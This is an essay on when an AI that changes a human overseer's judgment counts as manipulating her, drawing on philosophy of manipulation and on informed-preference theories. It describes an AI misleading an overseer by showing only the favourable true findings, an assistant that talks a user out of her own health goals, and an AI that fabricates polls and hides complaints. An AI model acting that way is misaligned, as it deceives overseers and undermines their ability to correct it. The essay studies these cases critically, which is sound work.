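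If Alice instead asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10 and he says "7", she expects no explanation beyond chance. Tiny machines may have nudged a neuron to produce the 7, but Christiano and colleagues do not require an AI to report that. They limit themselves to narrow elicitation, which means asking only questions with unambiguous answers in terms people already understand, and Alice has no explanation of Bob's choice that the machines could make false. They exclude subtle manipulation for the same reason. If someone cleverly talks a person into a position she wouldn't really endorse, narrow elicitation cannot distinguish the manipulation from ordinary noise, because the manipulation works for reasons she doesn't understand.

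Judging a new argument differs from both recalling a fact and picking a number at random. When the overseer hears the AI's case for closing the hospital and says "I agree", she isn't retrieving a stored answer, because she has never considered this argument before. Her answer isn't random either, because it is supposed to depend on the argument. A good argument may also change what she pays attention to and how much weight she gives it, which changes how she will judge the next one. So there is no fixed route, like the one in Bob's memory, to compare with what her brain did.

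The test for sensor tampering is whether an action changes the reading while the state stays fixed, and it runs into the same difficulty. The AI fails the test because the conversation changes her verdict but not the plan for the hospital. A friend who changed her verdict with a sound argument would fail it too. Cleaning a camera's lens also fails, but we can excuse it because we know what the picture should track. To excuse sound arguments, we would have to say what her verdict should track, and realists, ideal-response theorists and defenders of plain preference disagree about that.

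One could propose that a judgment is formed in the normal way when it responds to reasons. This explains why everyone would count electrodes that make an overseer say "I agree" to everything as tampering, since her answer no longer depends on what she hears. The proposal is less helpful when an AI picks true but one-sided evidence, or phrases its case to appeal to her vanity. These methods work through the same faculties as an honest argument, so to tell them apart from one we need to know which reasons are good and how much weight each deserves.

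A perfect brain scan would not show whether a human overseer judged well. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a strong hand. Bob has been betting confidently, and she decides to call, which ends the hand and pays the winner. She may want to win his money because her cards are good. Or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by losing, and has concluded from his confidence that he will win. These opposite aims lead to the same move. If Alice were a computer program, reading the code could reveal her aim, because one version would estimate her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's manner. However, this works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really stands for that, and neurons have no labels. With the right assumptions about what an overseer's neurons represent, a scan might show that she was weighing the AI's reasons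 and that no machine was moving her lips, but not whether she weighed those reasons well.

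## When is changing a person's mind tampering?

A person's verdict ought to change when someone gives her a good argument, so the simplest rule, that an AI must never change an overseer's mind, would be too strict. A similar rule for cameras would need few exceptions. If an overseer misread the ambulance times when she judged the hospital, she should revise her verdict after seeing the right ones. A rule that stopped the AI from showing them to her would leave her mistake uncorrected.

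The rule would also be hard to apply, because people often have no settled judgment until someone asks for one. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects research from psychology and economics on how people form preferences in the course of choosing. What people seem to prefer can depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate the options or price them, so even asking the overseer for her verdict can affect it. Kanwal and Tran also point out that some institutions shape preferences on purpose. Schools try to teach fairness and self-control, health services try to make people want to stop smoking, and few people regard either as an intrusion.

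So the rule has to permit legitimate revision, a change of mind that the person had good reason to make, and forbid manipulation, meaning any other influence. Philosophers have tried to draw this line for influence between people.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) sorts most definitions of manipulation into three groups: bypassing the other person's reason, tricking her, and pressuring her. In Noggle's running example, Irving wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans to do another. He has failed to convince her with reasons and won't use force. He might exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgment, or threaten to withdraw his friendship. Most people would call most of these tactics manipulative, so a good definition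 should include them and leave out honest persuasion.

The idea that manipulators bypass reason fits subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine it, where a message that flashes by too fast to notice makes someone buy a drink without thinking. It doesn't fit any of Irving's tactics, because Tonya notices the guilt or the threat, thinks about it, and decides. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum therefore define manipulation more loosely as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits framing effects well. There is some evidence that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die, and a patient may not notice that the wording affected her. But the definition wrongly excludes nagging, since a parent whose teenager nags for a new phone knows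 exactly what the teenager is doing and why.

A broader version counts any non-rational influence on a decision as manipulation. That includes nagging, but also dressing up for a job interview, since one smart outfit is hardly evidence of what someone is usually like. Graphic pictures of the effects of smoking are also an awkward case, because they can put people off smoking without telling them anything new. Fear seems a reasonable response to lung cancer, so appealing to it seems to be a kind of rational persuasion. But we then have to decide which emotional appeals are reasonable, and that is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

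On the trickery account, which Noggle defended in 1996, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and a person's attention if she dwells on something that matters little to the choice. This explains why Iago manipulates Othello, whom he tricks into false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy, and why a guilt trip is manipulative when the guilt is undeserved. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a paper critical of the trickery account, calls it the most influential account of manipulation. The account has trouble with peer pressure, because a boy who starts smoking to keep his friends may be right that they would otherwise drop him.

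Defenders of the trickery account disagree about whose standards decide whether a reason or a mental state is faulty. Some use the manipulator's own standards, so an AI manipulates the overseer if it gives her an argument that it believes is bad. Eliciting latent knowledge might in principle reveal that belief. But an AI could come to produce persuasive bad arguments without representing them as bad anywhere in its computation, like a salesman who believes his own pitch. Other defenders say the fault must be objective. Under that definition, the sincere salesman manipulates his customers too, but to apply it to the overseer we need to know whether the argument for closing the hospital is bad, which is what she was supposed to judge.

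Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote about informed consent in medicine, describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In their example, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. She isn't convinced that she should take it, but she does so to stay on good terms with him. This account covers nagging and emotional blackmail, and an AI could apply similar pressure by asking another round of tedious questions each time a plan is rejected. But it doesn't explain how Iago manipulates Othello, since he deceives him without pressuring him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most writers who describe manipulation as pressure apply that description to only some forms of manipulation.

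In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as either trickery or pressure, but this doesn't explain what the two have in common. In a 2025 book, Noggle proposes that both work by inducing a mistake, since someone who gives in to pressure acts against her own better judgment. Shlomo Cohen thinks no definition will work, because cases of manipulation only resemble one another to varying degrees and there is no sharp line between manipulation and ordinary influence.

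Michael Klenk's proposal is the most useful one for AI. He thinks manipulators are careless, in that they don't mind whether their methods show people any reasons to do what the manipulators want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications on a platform's users and keeps whatever makes them buy more or vote for a certain candidate. Klenk can call this manipulation even if nobody intends to mislead the users, because the algorithm selects for the effect regardless of reasons. Training on human approval can be careless in the same way, since it reinforces arguments that win approval whether or not they are sound.

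But a careless adviser can still give good advice. If a careless AI gives the overseer a sound argument and she accepts it because she understands it, she has good reason to change her mind. She can examine the argument herself, whereas the vault's owner can learn nothing from looped footage, even when it happens to be accurate.

Inferring manipulation from the verdict alone would be a mistake. Sarah Skwire made this objection to two economists who wrote about manipulative marketing. She suspected they called the marketing manipulative because they themselves thought its customers' choices were irrational, and she saw contempt for poorer people in that. Similarly, colleagues who want the hospital to stay open will be quick to say that the AI manipulated the overseer, while those who want it closed will say she finally saw sense.

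### What an outside observer could measure

Someone auditing an AI system for manipulation needs something to measure, and can't just consult intuitions about Iago as philosophers can. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) identify four features that a definition might use: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether the influence does harm. They don't settle on a definition but discuss how each feature could be measured.

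A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. In a causal influence diagram, the kind of graph Friedl and colleagues also used, this appears as a path from the system's action through the person to its reward. An AI trained on an overseer's approval has such a path, because its actions affect what she believes, her beliefs affect her approval, and her approval determines the reward. This is probably the easiest of the four features to establish, because an observer who knows how the system was trained can look for the path without an opinion about the hospital. But companies rarely give outsiders that information, and it isn't always clear which variables belong in the graph.

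An incentive is only weak evidence of manipulation, though. The system may never have learned to act on it. Even if it has, informing the overseer and deceiving her both work by changing her beliefs, so the same incentive can lead to good explanations or to flattery.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when it acts as though it plans how its influence will serve some objective. They make no claim about whether it has a mind. The definitions they review mostly require knowing what the system expects to happen and what it is trying to achieve, and nobody can simply read these off a large language model. It is more practical to test the system's behaviour by changing the situation so that its usual way of influencing people stops working, then seeing whether it finds another. If flattery no longer works on the overseer and the AI starts to alarm her instead, it was probably trying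 to get her approval all along. But a good teacher also tries a new explanation when a pupil doesn't follow the old one, so the test can show that the AI was trying to change the overseer's mind, but not that it was trying to mislead her.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully assents, and coercion if the person knows but doesn't assent. By that definition the nagging teenager is coercive, which seems too harsh. An observer can ask people whether they noticed the influence, but they may misunderstand how the system works, as its designers sometimes do. Asking people whether an AI changed their views also makes them more likely to say that it did, because people tend to agree with what an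 interviewer suggests. A less direct measure is how well people understand the system, for instance whether they can predict what it will do.

Harm is the hardest feature to measure. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues cite, an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. To apply this definition, an observer needs to know how she would have been without the action. If he compares her with how she was at the start, every lasting change looks suspicious, including what she learned from reading the news. He could instead estimate how she would have changed without the system, but he would have to decide what "without the system" means and which of the differences are bad for her. In realistic cases, these judgments will be politically contentious.

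Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving harm out and treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Under that definition, a program that chooses maths exercises for pupils manipulates them whenever it teaches them something. The program has an incentive to change what the pupils believe, it may adapt until it succeeds, and most pupils don't know how it picks the exercises. We approve of it because we think the pupils end up better off, which is the only one of these four judgments that depends on a baseline.

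### A change that the person directs herself

The standard might instead concern how a person's values changed, whatever she ends up valuing. Nora Ammann takes this approach in her workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, where she argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent them from changing legitimately. An AI that kept the overseer's present values fixed would therefore wrong her too, even if she never noticed, because she would lose the chance to improve them.

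Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. One finds it boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he begins to enjoy it. The other joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love it. Both end up with the same harmless taste, so the taste itself can't be the problem in the cult member's case. Ammann suggests that the difference is how far each person directed the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or reversed it. A third person gets hooked on jazz after a recommendation algorithm keeps showing them videos about it. Ammann thinks this case falls between the other two, neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

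This standard helps us judge the overseer's case, because we can ask whether she or the AI brought up closing the hospital, whether she could end the conversation, and whether she had time to consult other people. We could answer much of this from a transcript, and people who disagree about the hospital could agree on the answers. An argument can also be decisive and still meet the standard. Once the overseer has seen the right ambulance times, she can't choose to believe the wrong ones again, but she was free not to look at the right ones and is free to check them.

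However, a person can direct the whole process and still end up with a belief she shouldn't have. An overseer might ask for the evidence, read it at her own pace and be free to stop at any point. If the AI has left out half of the evidence, that freedom doesn't help much, because she has no sign that she needs to use it.

### Ten true findings

Say the question is whether closing the town's hospital would save lives, since the larger one has more experienced surgeons. The overseer starts at even odds. There are ten relevant findings, all of them true. Five are twice as likely to turn up if the closure would save lives as if it wouldn't, so each of these doubles the odds. The other five are half as likely, so each halves the odds. The findings are independent, in the sense that once we know whether the closure would save lives, learning one finding tells us nothing more about the others. The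 effects then multiply, and an overseer who sees all ten ends up where she began:

$$1 \times 2^5 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 1.$$

She should still think it 50% likely that the closure would save lives. Now suppose that the AI tells her only about the five favourable findings. The odds become

$$1 \times 2^5 = 32,$$

or 32 to 1, which is a probability of 32/33, about 97%. As she reads, her confidence rises from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and finally 97%.

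The AI has told her nothing false, and each step in her reasoning looks right, because a finding of this kind should normally double the odds. Someone who checks the AI's report sentence by sentence will therefore approve all of it. The problem is that the AI picked findings according to which side they supported, and the overseer didn't allow for this. Carroll and colleagues give a simpler example, in which someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real recent crashes.

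How much the five findings should change her mind depends on how the AI chose them. If they were the only research on the question, she would be right to be 97% confident. If she knows that there are ten findings and that the AI shows her every favourable one and no others, she can infer that the other five were unfavourable and return to 50%.

In an intermediate case, suppose she knows only that the AI reports five favourable findings, picked at random, whenever at least five of the ten are favourable. Suppose each finding has a 2/3 chance of being favourable if the closure would save lives and a 1/3 chance if it wouldn't, which is why a favourable finding doubles the odds. At least five of the ten will then be favourable about 92% of the time if the closure would save lives, and about 21% of the time if it wouldn't. The AI's report should therefore move her to odds of about 4.3 to 1, or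 81%. The same five sentences can justify 97%, 81% or 50%, and she can't tell which from the sentences alone.

The AI didn't pressure her, and it didn't bypass her reason, because she thought about each finding. The trickery account does apply, because she ends up with far more confidence than the evidence supports and gives all her attention to one side of it. It is less clear whether Ammann's standard applies, because she directed her own reading but didn't know what she was choosing from.

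An AI has to leave things out, because an overseer could never finish reading everything it knows about hospitals. That doesn't excuse omitting a fact to keep the overseer from changing their mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar excuse for nudges, which are deliberate, subtle influences meant to help people choose better. A surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, so some people conclude that choosing the order deliberately can't be manipulation. Noggle replies with the example of Jones, who is taking a crowded train to a job interview. Jones is bound to bump into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

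The example is easier than most real disputes because it gives a complete list of findings and how much each one changes the odds. We can therefore calculate the right answer, 50%, and see how far the overseer's 97% is from it. Nobody has a complete list of considerations about what a town owes its residents, and people who disagree about the hospital will often disagree about how much each consideration should count. Requiring balance wouldn't solve this, because an AI could present five points for the closure and five against and still mislead the overseer by choosing weak points for one side. An observer would have to know which points are weak to catch it.

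### Would she object if she knew?

One natural reply is that we may not need to know the right verdict or the right weights. We can show the overseer exactly how the AI influenced her and see whether she objects. By this test, the influence was manipulation if she objects and legitimate if she doesn't. An advantage is that it relies on her own standards and doesn't require us to take a side on the hospital. It also gives the right result for the ten findings, since almost anyone in her position would object on learning that the AI had withheld the five unfavourable ones.

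Carroll and colleagues suggest something close to this for recommender systems. A platform could ask people beforehand how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and ask them after a change whether they approve of the change. They admit that this still requires some value judgments. Some wishes people express about their own future may be wrong to respect, and what users want for themselves can conflict with the company's profits.

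One problem with the test is that a person may give different answers before and after the influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly without guilt, and she endorses what the assistant did. The assistant therefore passes the test if we ask her afterwards, but it might have failed if we had asked her at the start, when she might have found this outcome horrifying.

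We probably side with the earlier Alice, but this can't be because she came first. In another of the paper's examples, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. At first, Bob wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, but if he became a believer, he would want it to always show them. The paper points out that the influence may seem desirable if we change the story but keep the mathematics the same. For instance, Bob could start out in a cult, and the AI could show him material that leads him to leave. He would object at first and be grateful afterwards, and most of us would side with the later Bob. Bob objects beforehand and approves afterwards in both stories, so we must be telling them apart by our own view of which Bob sees things more clearly.

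The overseer's objection is a judgment that the AI can influence. Over many conversations, the AI might persuade her that a good adviser spares people distracting evidence. She would then see that the five findings were missing and not mind. To find out whether the AI had tampered with this attitude, we could ask whether she objects to how she acquired it. But her answer would be another judgment that the AI might have influenced. Each answer is a reliable check on the previous one only if the AI hasn't influenced it too.

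The test also requires someone to tell her how the AI influenced her. A complete account of a long conversation, including what went on inside the model, would be too much for her to take in, so whoever writes the account has to choose what to include. If the AI writes it, it could use the trick with the ten findings again. It could truthfully say that it showed her a table of ambulance times because she had asked about them, and leave out that it waited until she was tired to bring up the closure. An independent investigator would be less likely to do this, but he too has to decide which influences to mention, and his wording may affect whether she objects.

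Even when nobody has interfered with the overseer's answer, whether she objects is not quite the same as whether she was manipulated. The philosopher Sarah Buss denies that autonomous people would refuse all manipulation. She points out that courtship involves a good deal of it, and that people are often glad of it. The overseer might also object to something harmless. If she learned that good writing had made the AI's case easier for her to accept, she might feel embarrassed, but that wouldn't make the case any worse.

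A defender of the test can ask for her objections before the AI has had any chance to affect them, which is probably the best practical version of the test. She could say that she wants to hear the evidence against every recommendation and doesn't want the AI to flatter her, and an auditor could then hold the AI to that. But she can't foresee every way an AI might influence her, so her rules will have gaps. She might also object in advance to hearing any case for closing a hospital, and respecting this wish would leave her unable to correct a mistake. And if an earlier manipulator had shaped her standards, asking her early would only preserve that manipulator's influence.

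Alternatively, the defender can count only the objections the person would make if she knew everything relevant and thought about it carefully for a long time. That removes hasty and ill-informed objections. But it brings back the informed human and the reflective human as baselines, so the test can't replace a baseline. Wei Dai and Paul Christiano have debated the reflective human at length.

Still, the test works well in many ordinary cases. Suppose the overseer learns that the expert who recommended the closure was being paid by the buyer of the site, or that the AI invented a deadline to hurry her, or that it mentioned only the survival rate of an operation. Someone other than the AI can explain each of these influences in a sentence. She objects because of standards she held long before, and most people on either side of the question would object too. The remedy is usually obvious as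 well, because she can look at the missing findings or the mortality rate and judge again. By contrast, if we tell her that the AI showed her the corrected ambulance times because it predicted they would change her mind, she can check them with the ambulance service and keep her new verdict.

In these cases, the AI affected one judgment, and the overseer could still assess it using the rest of her outlook. The test is much less reliable when the AI has slowly influenced the standards she judges by. After a year of daily conversations with the AI, an overseer who used to ask what a town owes its residents might think of hospitals mainly in terms of cost per patient. If we showed her the full record of those conversations, she might well say that the AI had taught her to think clearly, and we couldn't tell from the record alone whether she was right.

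## Is the standard what a fully informed person would judge?

People often change a judgment when they learn a fact they had missed. The informed-human baseline therefore defines an overseer's untampered judgment as the one she would make if she knew all the relevant facts. Let $J(h, F)$ be the judgment that overseer $h$ would make given the set $F$ of relevant facts. An AI that talks to her then informs her if it moves her judgment towards $J(h, F)$, and tampers with her if it moves her judgment away.

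In the SmartVault this works well. An owner watching looped footage judges that the diamond is safe. If she learns that the footage is fake, she stops trusting it, and if she also learns that the robber left with the diamond, she judges that it is gone. Because $F$ includes the diamond's location, $J(h, F)$ will be right for any owner who can make simple inferences. She would also reach the same answer whichever fact she learned first.

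Desires can improve in a similar way. Loeb (1995) describes a thirsty man who no longer wants to drink from a glass once he learns that it holds poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged loses the desire on learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. A philosopher who dreams of becoming a lifeguard is less keen when he hears that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. In each case the new fact seems to have improved the person's desires. The lifeguard case is a little different, because the philosopher had overlooked something rather than mistaken one thing for another, and he still has to decide how much pay matters to him.

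### The version Google DeepMind uses

An AI that is more capable than its overseers will often act on facts they don't know. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets a target for oversight in which feedback on an AI's output is as good as a person could give if she "understood all of the reasons that the AI system produced that output" and "had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision". Her unlimited reflection makes her a reflective human, and her understanding of the AI's reasons makes her an informed human whose $F$ is whatever the AI knew when it acted.

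The method is called amplified oversight because AI systems help the person see those reasons. A lawyer would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but if a second AI points to a suspected flaw in a few lines, she can quickly judge whether it is one.

If $F$ is limited to what the AI knew, some harmful actions will be approved. Suppose an AI designs a compound that turns out to be destructive in a way it had no information about. An overseer who knew everything the AI knew would have approved the design. Shah and colleagues accept this and classify the case as a mistake that needs other safeguards, because they want to catch an AI that acts for reasons its designers would reject.

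On the other hand, they use "knew" very broadly, to include habits that training has built into the system but that the system can't put into words, much as a person may have an unconscious bias. Some of these habits may come from statistical patterns in huge amounts of data and have no short description in any language. It isn't clear what it would mean for an overseer to understand such a habit, beyond being told that it exists.

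Shah and colleagues' underlying principle is that developers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI knew and always "correctly" endorsed its outputs. The specification determines which endorsements are correct for a piece of code, but for a plan to close a hospital, "correctly" assumes the standard that the baseline was supposed to provide. The researchers also warn that people may be biased even on fairly simple questions, and suggest modelling the biases and correcting for them. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that we can't tell from behaviour alone which of a person's dispositions are biases and which are values.

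### What Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton added

Philosophers used the idea of a fully informed person to explain what is good for someone long before anyone wanted to apply it to AI. John Stuart Mill suggested that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who have experienced both. Later writers replaced Mill's experienced judges with a better-informed version of the person whose good is in question.

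Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, considered identifying a person's good with what she would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. An overseer may know that an ambulance will take forty minutes to arrive but have little idea what it is like to wait that long beside someone who can't breathe. She lacks the emotional part of the forecast, so by Sidgwick's standard she isn't fully informed.

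Richard Brandt turned the forecast into a procedure, which he called "cognitive psychotherapy" in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A person repeatedly confronts a desire with the relevant information, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it survived this. He excluded evaluative language and the influence of other people's prestige because he didn't want a therapist to talk anyone into anything.

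However, repetition can weaken even a reasonable desire. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, which is critical of Brandt, quotes his reply that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure "would actually diminish it". The book objects that "would actually" still refers to an imagined treatment, so it doesn't exclude much. Suppose an AI showed the overseer the same accurate table of surgical deaths every morning for a year, until she no longer cared whether the town kept its hospital. Brandt's test seems to imply that her attachment had been irrational all along, but it would be at least as natural to say that the AI had worn her down.

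In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what her fully and vividly informed self, free of errors in reasoning, would want her actual self to want or pursue. What the informed self would want for her own use is the wrong standard, because her needs differ from those of her actual self. Someone who knows every path in a forest, for example, has no use for a map, but she would want a lost walker to have one. Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts. For the hospital, $J(h, F)$ becomes the advice that an informed version of the overseer would give to the overseer as she is.

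### Why should information give a judgment authority?

If people's attitudes make things good or bad for them, it is not obvious why the attitudes they would have under other conditions should count for more than their actual ones. David Enoch made this point in *Why Idealize?* (2005), comparing an informed judge to a watch. We charge a watch's battery and clean its mechanism because we want it to show the right time, and the right time doesn't depend on the watch. If the right time were whatever the watch showed, nobody would have a reason to repair it.

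A moral realist can therefore justify idealizing the overseer, because he sees her as an instrument for detecting moral facts. Enoch is arguing against the subjectivist, who thinks that attitudes themselves set the standard. The subjectivist could say that informed desires give more plausible answers than actual ones. Enoch replies that plausible answers aren't enough to support a theory, and that adding idealization just to get them is ad hoc. The subjectivist could also argue that people gather information before important choices, which suggests that informed desires have more authority. Enoch thinks people do this because they implicitly believe in independent facts about value, which information helps them find.

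One might answer that we need to idealize to allow for people being wrong. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, argues against the view that something is wrong for you just because you disapprove of it. Anyone who holds that view must think that she is already as morally discerning as she could be, and so has nothing to gain from reflection. This is a good reason to want some difference between judging and judging rightly, but it doesn't explain why that difference should depend on information. Enoch could also say that wanting such a difference is itself a sign of belief in independent moral facts.

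Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the subjectivist a better answer. His example is a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. The marriage she wants is the one she imagines, which isn't available. Information matters because it makes her desire respond to the option as it really is. As with the watch, idealization helps her see an independent fact, but here that fact is what the marriage would be like. Whether the marriage would be good for her can still depend on what she wants once she sees it clearly.

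He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They can design the test without knowing which flavour will win, so they aren't rigging it to give an answer they already favour.

The argument carries over well to oversight. An overseer who approves the closure because she thinks the ambulances take ten minutes has approved a plan that nobody can carry out. We can care about $J(h, F)$ for this reason without settling whether moral facts exist. The argument also gives some guidance about what belongs in $F$. It should include the real ambulance times, because they correct her picture of the plan, but not news that a colleague she despises also wants to keep the hospital open, even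 though that might well change her vote.

Enoch was not satisfied and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But his challenge damages the baseline less than a condition Sobel places on his own defence. An idealization loses the rationale Sobel offers for it if it can't give the person an accurate forecast of her options. Sobel had argued in 1994 that no idealization could give a person such a forecast of every life open to her.

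### Can one person take it all in?

In one of Sobel's examples, the informed adviser has to know what each of a person's possible first kisses would have been like. Once she has experienced a few, she can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone. Wiping her memory after each kiss would fix this, but then she couldn't compare them. If we restored all the memories at the end, she would judge each first kiss as someone who has had hundreds.

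Rosati makes the problem more general. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, contrasts choosing between lives with choosing between ice creams. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't leave a person with different tastes than eating peach would. But someone choosing between a life spent attending to other people's feelings and a life spent stubbornly ignoring them is also choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. To appreciate either life fully, a normal person must already be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change her psychology so readily that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Sobel argued in the earlier paper, as quoted by Murphy (1999), that the limits that full information removes play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

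Norlin replies that Rosati hasn't proved such an adviser impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. He also suggests a more modest baseline, on which a person is informed when she knows everything she is capable of knowing. This avoids the chameleon and is probably enough for many choices. To compare two hospital plans, the overseer could learn most of what matters by talking to some patients and surgeons and riding in an ambulance, without living every life in the town.

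The modest version, which considers only what an overseer is capable of knowing, is less reassuring when the AI knows far more than she could absorb. Her knowledge may then leave out the AI's actual reasons, which is why Google DeepMind's standard requires more. The full problem also returns for plans that would change what people are like. If an AI proposed to raise a generation of children in an entirely new way, no adviser could easily judge the result both as someone raised that way and as someone raised the old way.

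### Would she have to listen to her adviser?

Rosati also argues that even if a fully informed adviser can exist, her wishes may lack authority over the real person. To understand the person's options fully, the adviser may need emotional capacities that the person lacks. For example, a woman may freely point out her friends' faults. To grasp how much this hurts them, her adviser has to empathize with them, and may then wish that she would stop. If the woman herself has no empathy, she may not care what this more sensitive version of her wants. In Norlin's comparison, if someone hates chocolate, the wishes of an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her give her no reason to order a chocolate pie.

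Railton's account already includes a reply, because the adviser doesn't have to share the person's desires. He may love chocolate and still advise her not to order the pie, because he is asking what to want for someone who hates it. Railton wanted an account of a person's good that wouldn't be "intolerably alienating" to her, so the advice has to connect with what could engage her as she is. Sobel adds that she doesn't have to want the thing already for the advice to connect in this way. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" appeals to the child's own tastes, and visitors who ask locals about restaurants don't feel threatened by desires they haven't formed yet.

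This answers the chocolate case, but the case of the woman without empathy is harder. Her adviser wants something for her that she might never come to want. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, proposes counting a person's ideals among her motives. If the woman would like to be kinder, her adviser speaks for that wish, even though the friends' feelings don't move her now. If she has no such ideal, the adviser may be right about the friends, but it is hard to see why his advice should count as her own judgment.

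An AI could abuse the gap between a person and her adviser. Shah and colleagues imagine one that plans a city in which every neighbourhood has the layout it considers best. It knows that most people wouldn't like the plan, but believes that they would agree "if they knew better". It persuades the planners, fabricates polls that show popular support, and hides complaints. This AI fails a literal reading of the fully informed standard, because Shah and colleagues add that it knows people would object if they had all the relevant information. The residents can't verify that, however, because they hear only the AI's claim about what wiser versions of themselves would say, and a false claim would sound the same as a true one.

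### The same fact in another form

Even if we found an adviser with enough capacity and the right authority, someone would still have to give them the facts. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, objected that a fact can reach a person only in some form, and that the form can affect how they respond.

He takes up Brandt's example of a Harvard professor considering a job offer in Los Angeles. Brandt advises the professor to ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy. Suppose the commute is one of the relevant facts. The professor could read that he would spend 400 hours a year in the car, see a map, or watch a film of a man sitting in traffic. All three accurately represent the same commute, but he might take the job after reading the figure and turn it down after watching the film. The question of what he would prefer given the facts has no answer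 until someone specifies which version he gets.

Brandt's requirement of vividness doesn't determine which representation is right. A film of the drive is more vivid than a number, but it could show the traffic or the beach at the end, the most tedious hour or the most beautiful one. Sidgwick's emotional forecast helps with the commute, because the right representation would be the one that gives the professor the feelings he would really have in the car. It helps much less with a fact about other people, such as 12 extra deaths a year across a region. The overseer would have no experience of 12 deaths a year if the plan went ahead, so we can't use a forecast of her feelings to decide whether she should see a number or twelve photographs.

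A defender can reply that the overseer should see both the photographs and the number. This is sensible, and it removes the cruder framing effects, such as when a patient hears only the survival rate of an operation. But the photographs don't correct for the number the way the death rate corrects for the survival rate. The overseer now has two accurate representations that lead her toward different judgments, and she has to see one of them first.

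### Two overseers and two facts

Clara and Nadia begin with exactly the same outlook, and each has to judge the plan to close the hospital. There are two relevant facts. The larger hospital's surgeons would save several lives a year, and many of the town's old people would die too far away for their families to sit with them. Suppose that each fact has a strength of 10. If an overseer gives weight $w$ to saving lives and $1 - w$ to keeping families together, the value she puts on the closure is

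$$V = 10w - 10(1 - w).$$

She approves when $V$ is positive. Both start with $w = 0.5$, which would leave them undecided.

Each overseer spends a day on surgical records and a day with the families of dying patients to understand the facts properly. These days also affect what the overseers think a hospital is for. Suppose the first day moves an overseer's weight by 0.3 towards what she has just studied. The second day moves it by only 0.15, because she now takes things in from an existing point of view.

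| Overseer | First day | Weight on lives after it | Second day | Final weight on lives | $V$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | Surgical records | 0.80 | Families | 0.65 | +3 | Close |
| Nadia | Families | 0.20 | Surgical records | 0.35 | −3 | Keep open |

At the end, both women know both facts in full, believe nothing false and have forgotten nothing. They started as the same person, so $J(h, F)$ has two opposite values for the same $h$ and $F$. The numbers are invented, and we shouldn't expect every pair of facts to have this effect. But the baseline works only if the order makes no difference, and the definition doesn't ensure that.

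In textbook probability theory, the order in which a rational person receives evidence doesn't affect her final beliefs. In the example of the ten findings, the odds multiply, so the overseer ends at the same figure whatever order she reads them in. But Clara and Nadia agree about what would happen if the hospital closed, and probability theory has no rule for how much a person should care about it. If we called the shift in their weights a bias and insisted on the original 0.5, we would have to deny that anyone could learn from a day with the families how much it matters to sit with a dying parent, which is the sort of thing the emotional forecast was supposed to teach.

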